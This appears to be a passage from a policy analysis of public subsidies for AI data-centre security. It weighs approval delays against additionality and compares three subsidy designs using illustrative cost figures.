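Strict tests take time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the SL5 Task Force thinks that without a special effort, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems reach important thresholds in automating AI research. Approval systems can also become overloaded. Mitch and colleagues report that delays in the American programme for approving cloud services led some agencies to use unapproved services.

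Developers have strong reasons not to wait for a subsidy decision. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost is proportional to the length of the delay, three months would cost about $125 million. A developer who could get $50 million for extra security would therefore rather build the ordinary version now than wait three months for a decision. The extra security could then be lost permanently, because security features are cheaper to include from the start and sometimes impossible to add later, according to the think tank IAPS's report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

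The right length for an additionality review depends on how much harm the protection would prevent. Suppose that with a one-month review, $50 million of a subsidy goes to spending that firms would have done anyway, while with a nine-month review only $20 million does. The longer review saves $30 million but delays protection by eight months. The shorter review is therefore better if the protection would prevent more than $3.75 million of expected harm a month. For the weights of a leading model, the expected harm could easily exceed that amount.

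Officials could avoid some of the delay by letting work begin as soon as the developer has handed over its budgets and the assessor has recorded its existing defences. They could promise 30% of the cost immediately and decide later whether to pay up to 60%. Guaranteeing part of the subsidy reduces the uncertainty that, as with the Dutch grants, discourages the applicants whose decisions the subsidy could change. But the guarantee also means some money will go to developers that would have acted anyway.

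### Three designs compared

The numbers in this table are illustrative, not estimates. The first two rows concern the developer that spends $100 million this year and plans to spend $200 million next year. The last row covers several developers.

| Design | Public cost | Extra spending | Additionality ratio | Wait before work starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match on spending above last year's, capped at $50m | $50m | $0 | 0 | 1 month |
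| 50% of the cost of closing an assessed gap, with half held back until tests | $50m | $80m | 1.6 | 6 months |
| Shared research or a prototype | $50m | $40m | 0.8 | 3 months |

In the gap-based design, the assessor finds $100 million of missing controls, and the developer would have bought $20 million of them anyway. If assessment and testing cost the government another $5 million, the ratio falls to 1.45. In the last row, developers cut their own research by $10 million because the government is doing some of it.

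The gap-based grant does best only if the assessor is mostly right. If the developer would have bought $60 million of the missing controls anyway, the extra spending falls to $40 million and the ratio to 0.8, the same as for shared research. The grant would also take longer and require more intrusive checks. A government that needs to act quickly could first fund research and a prototype, which depend least on knowing any developer's plans. Meanwhile, auditors could collect developers' budgets and assessors could inspect their defences, since a later grant to developers would require both steps.
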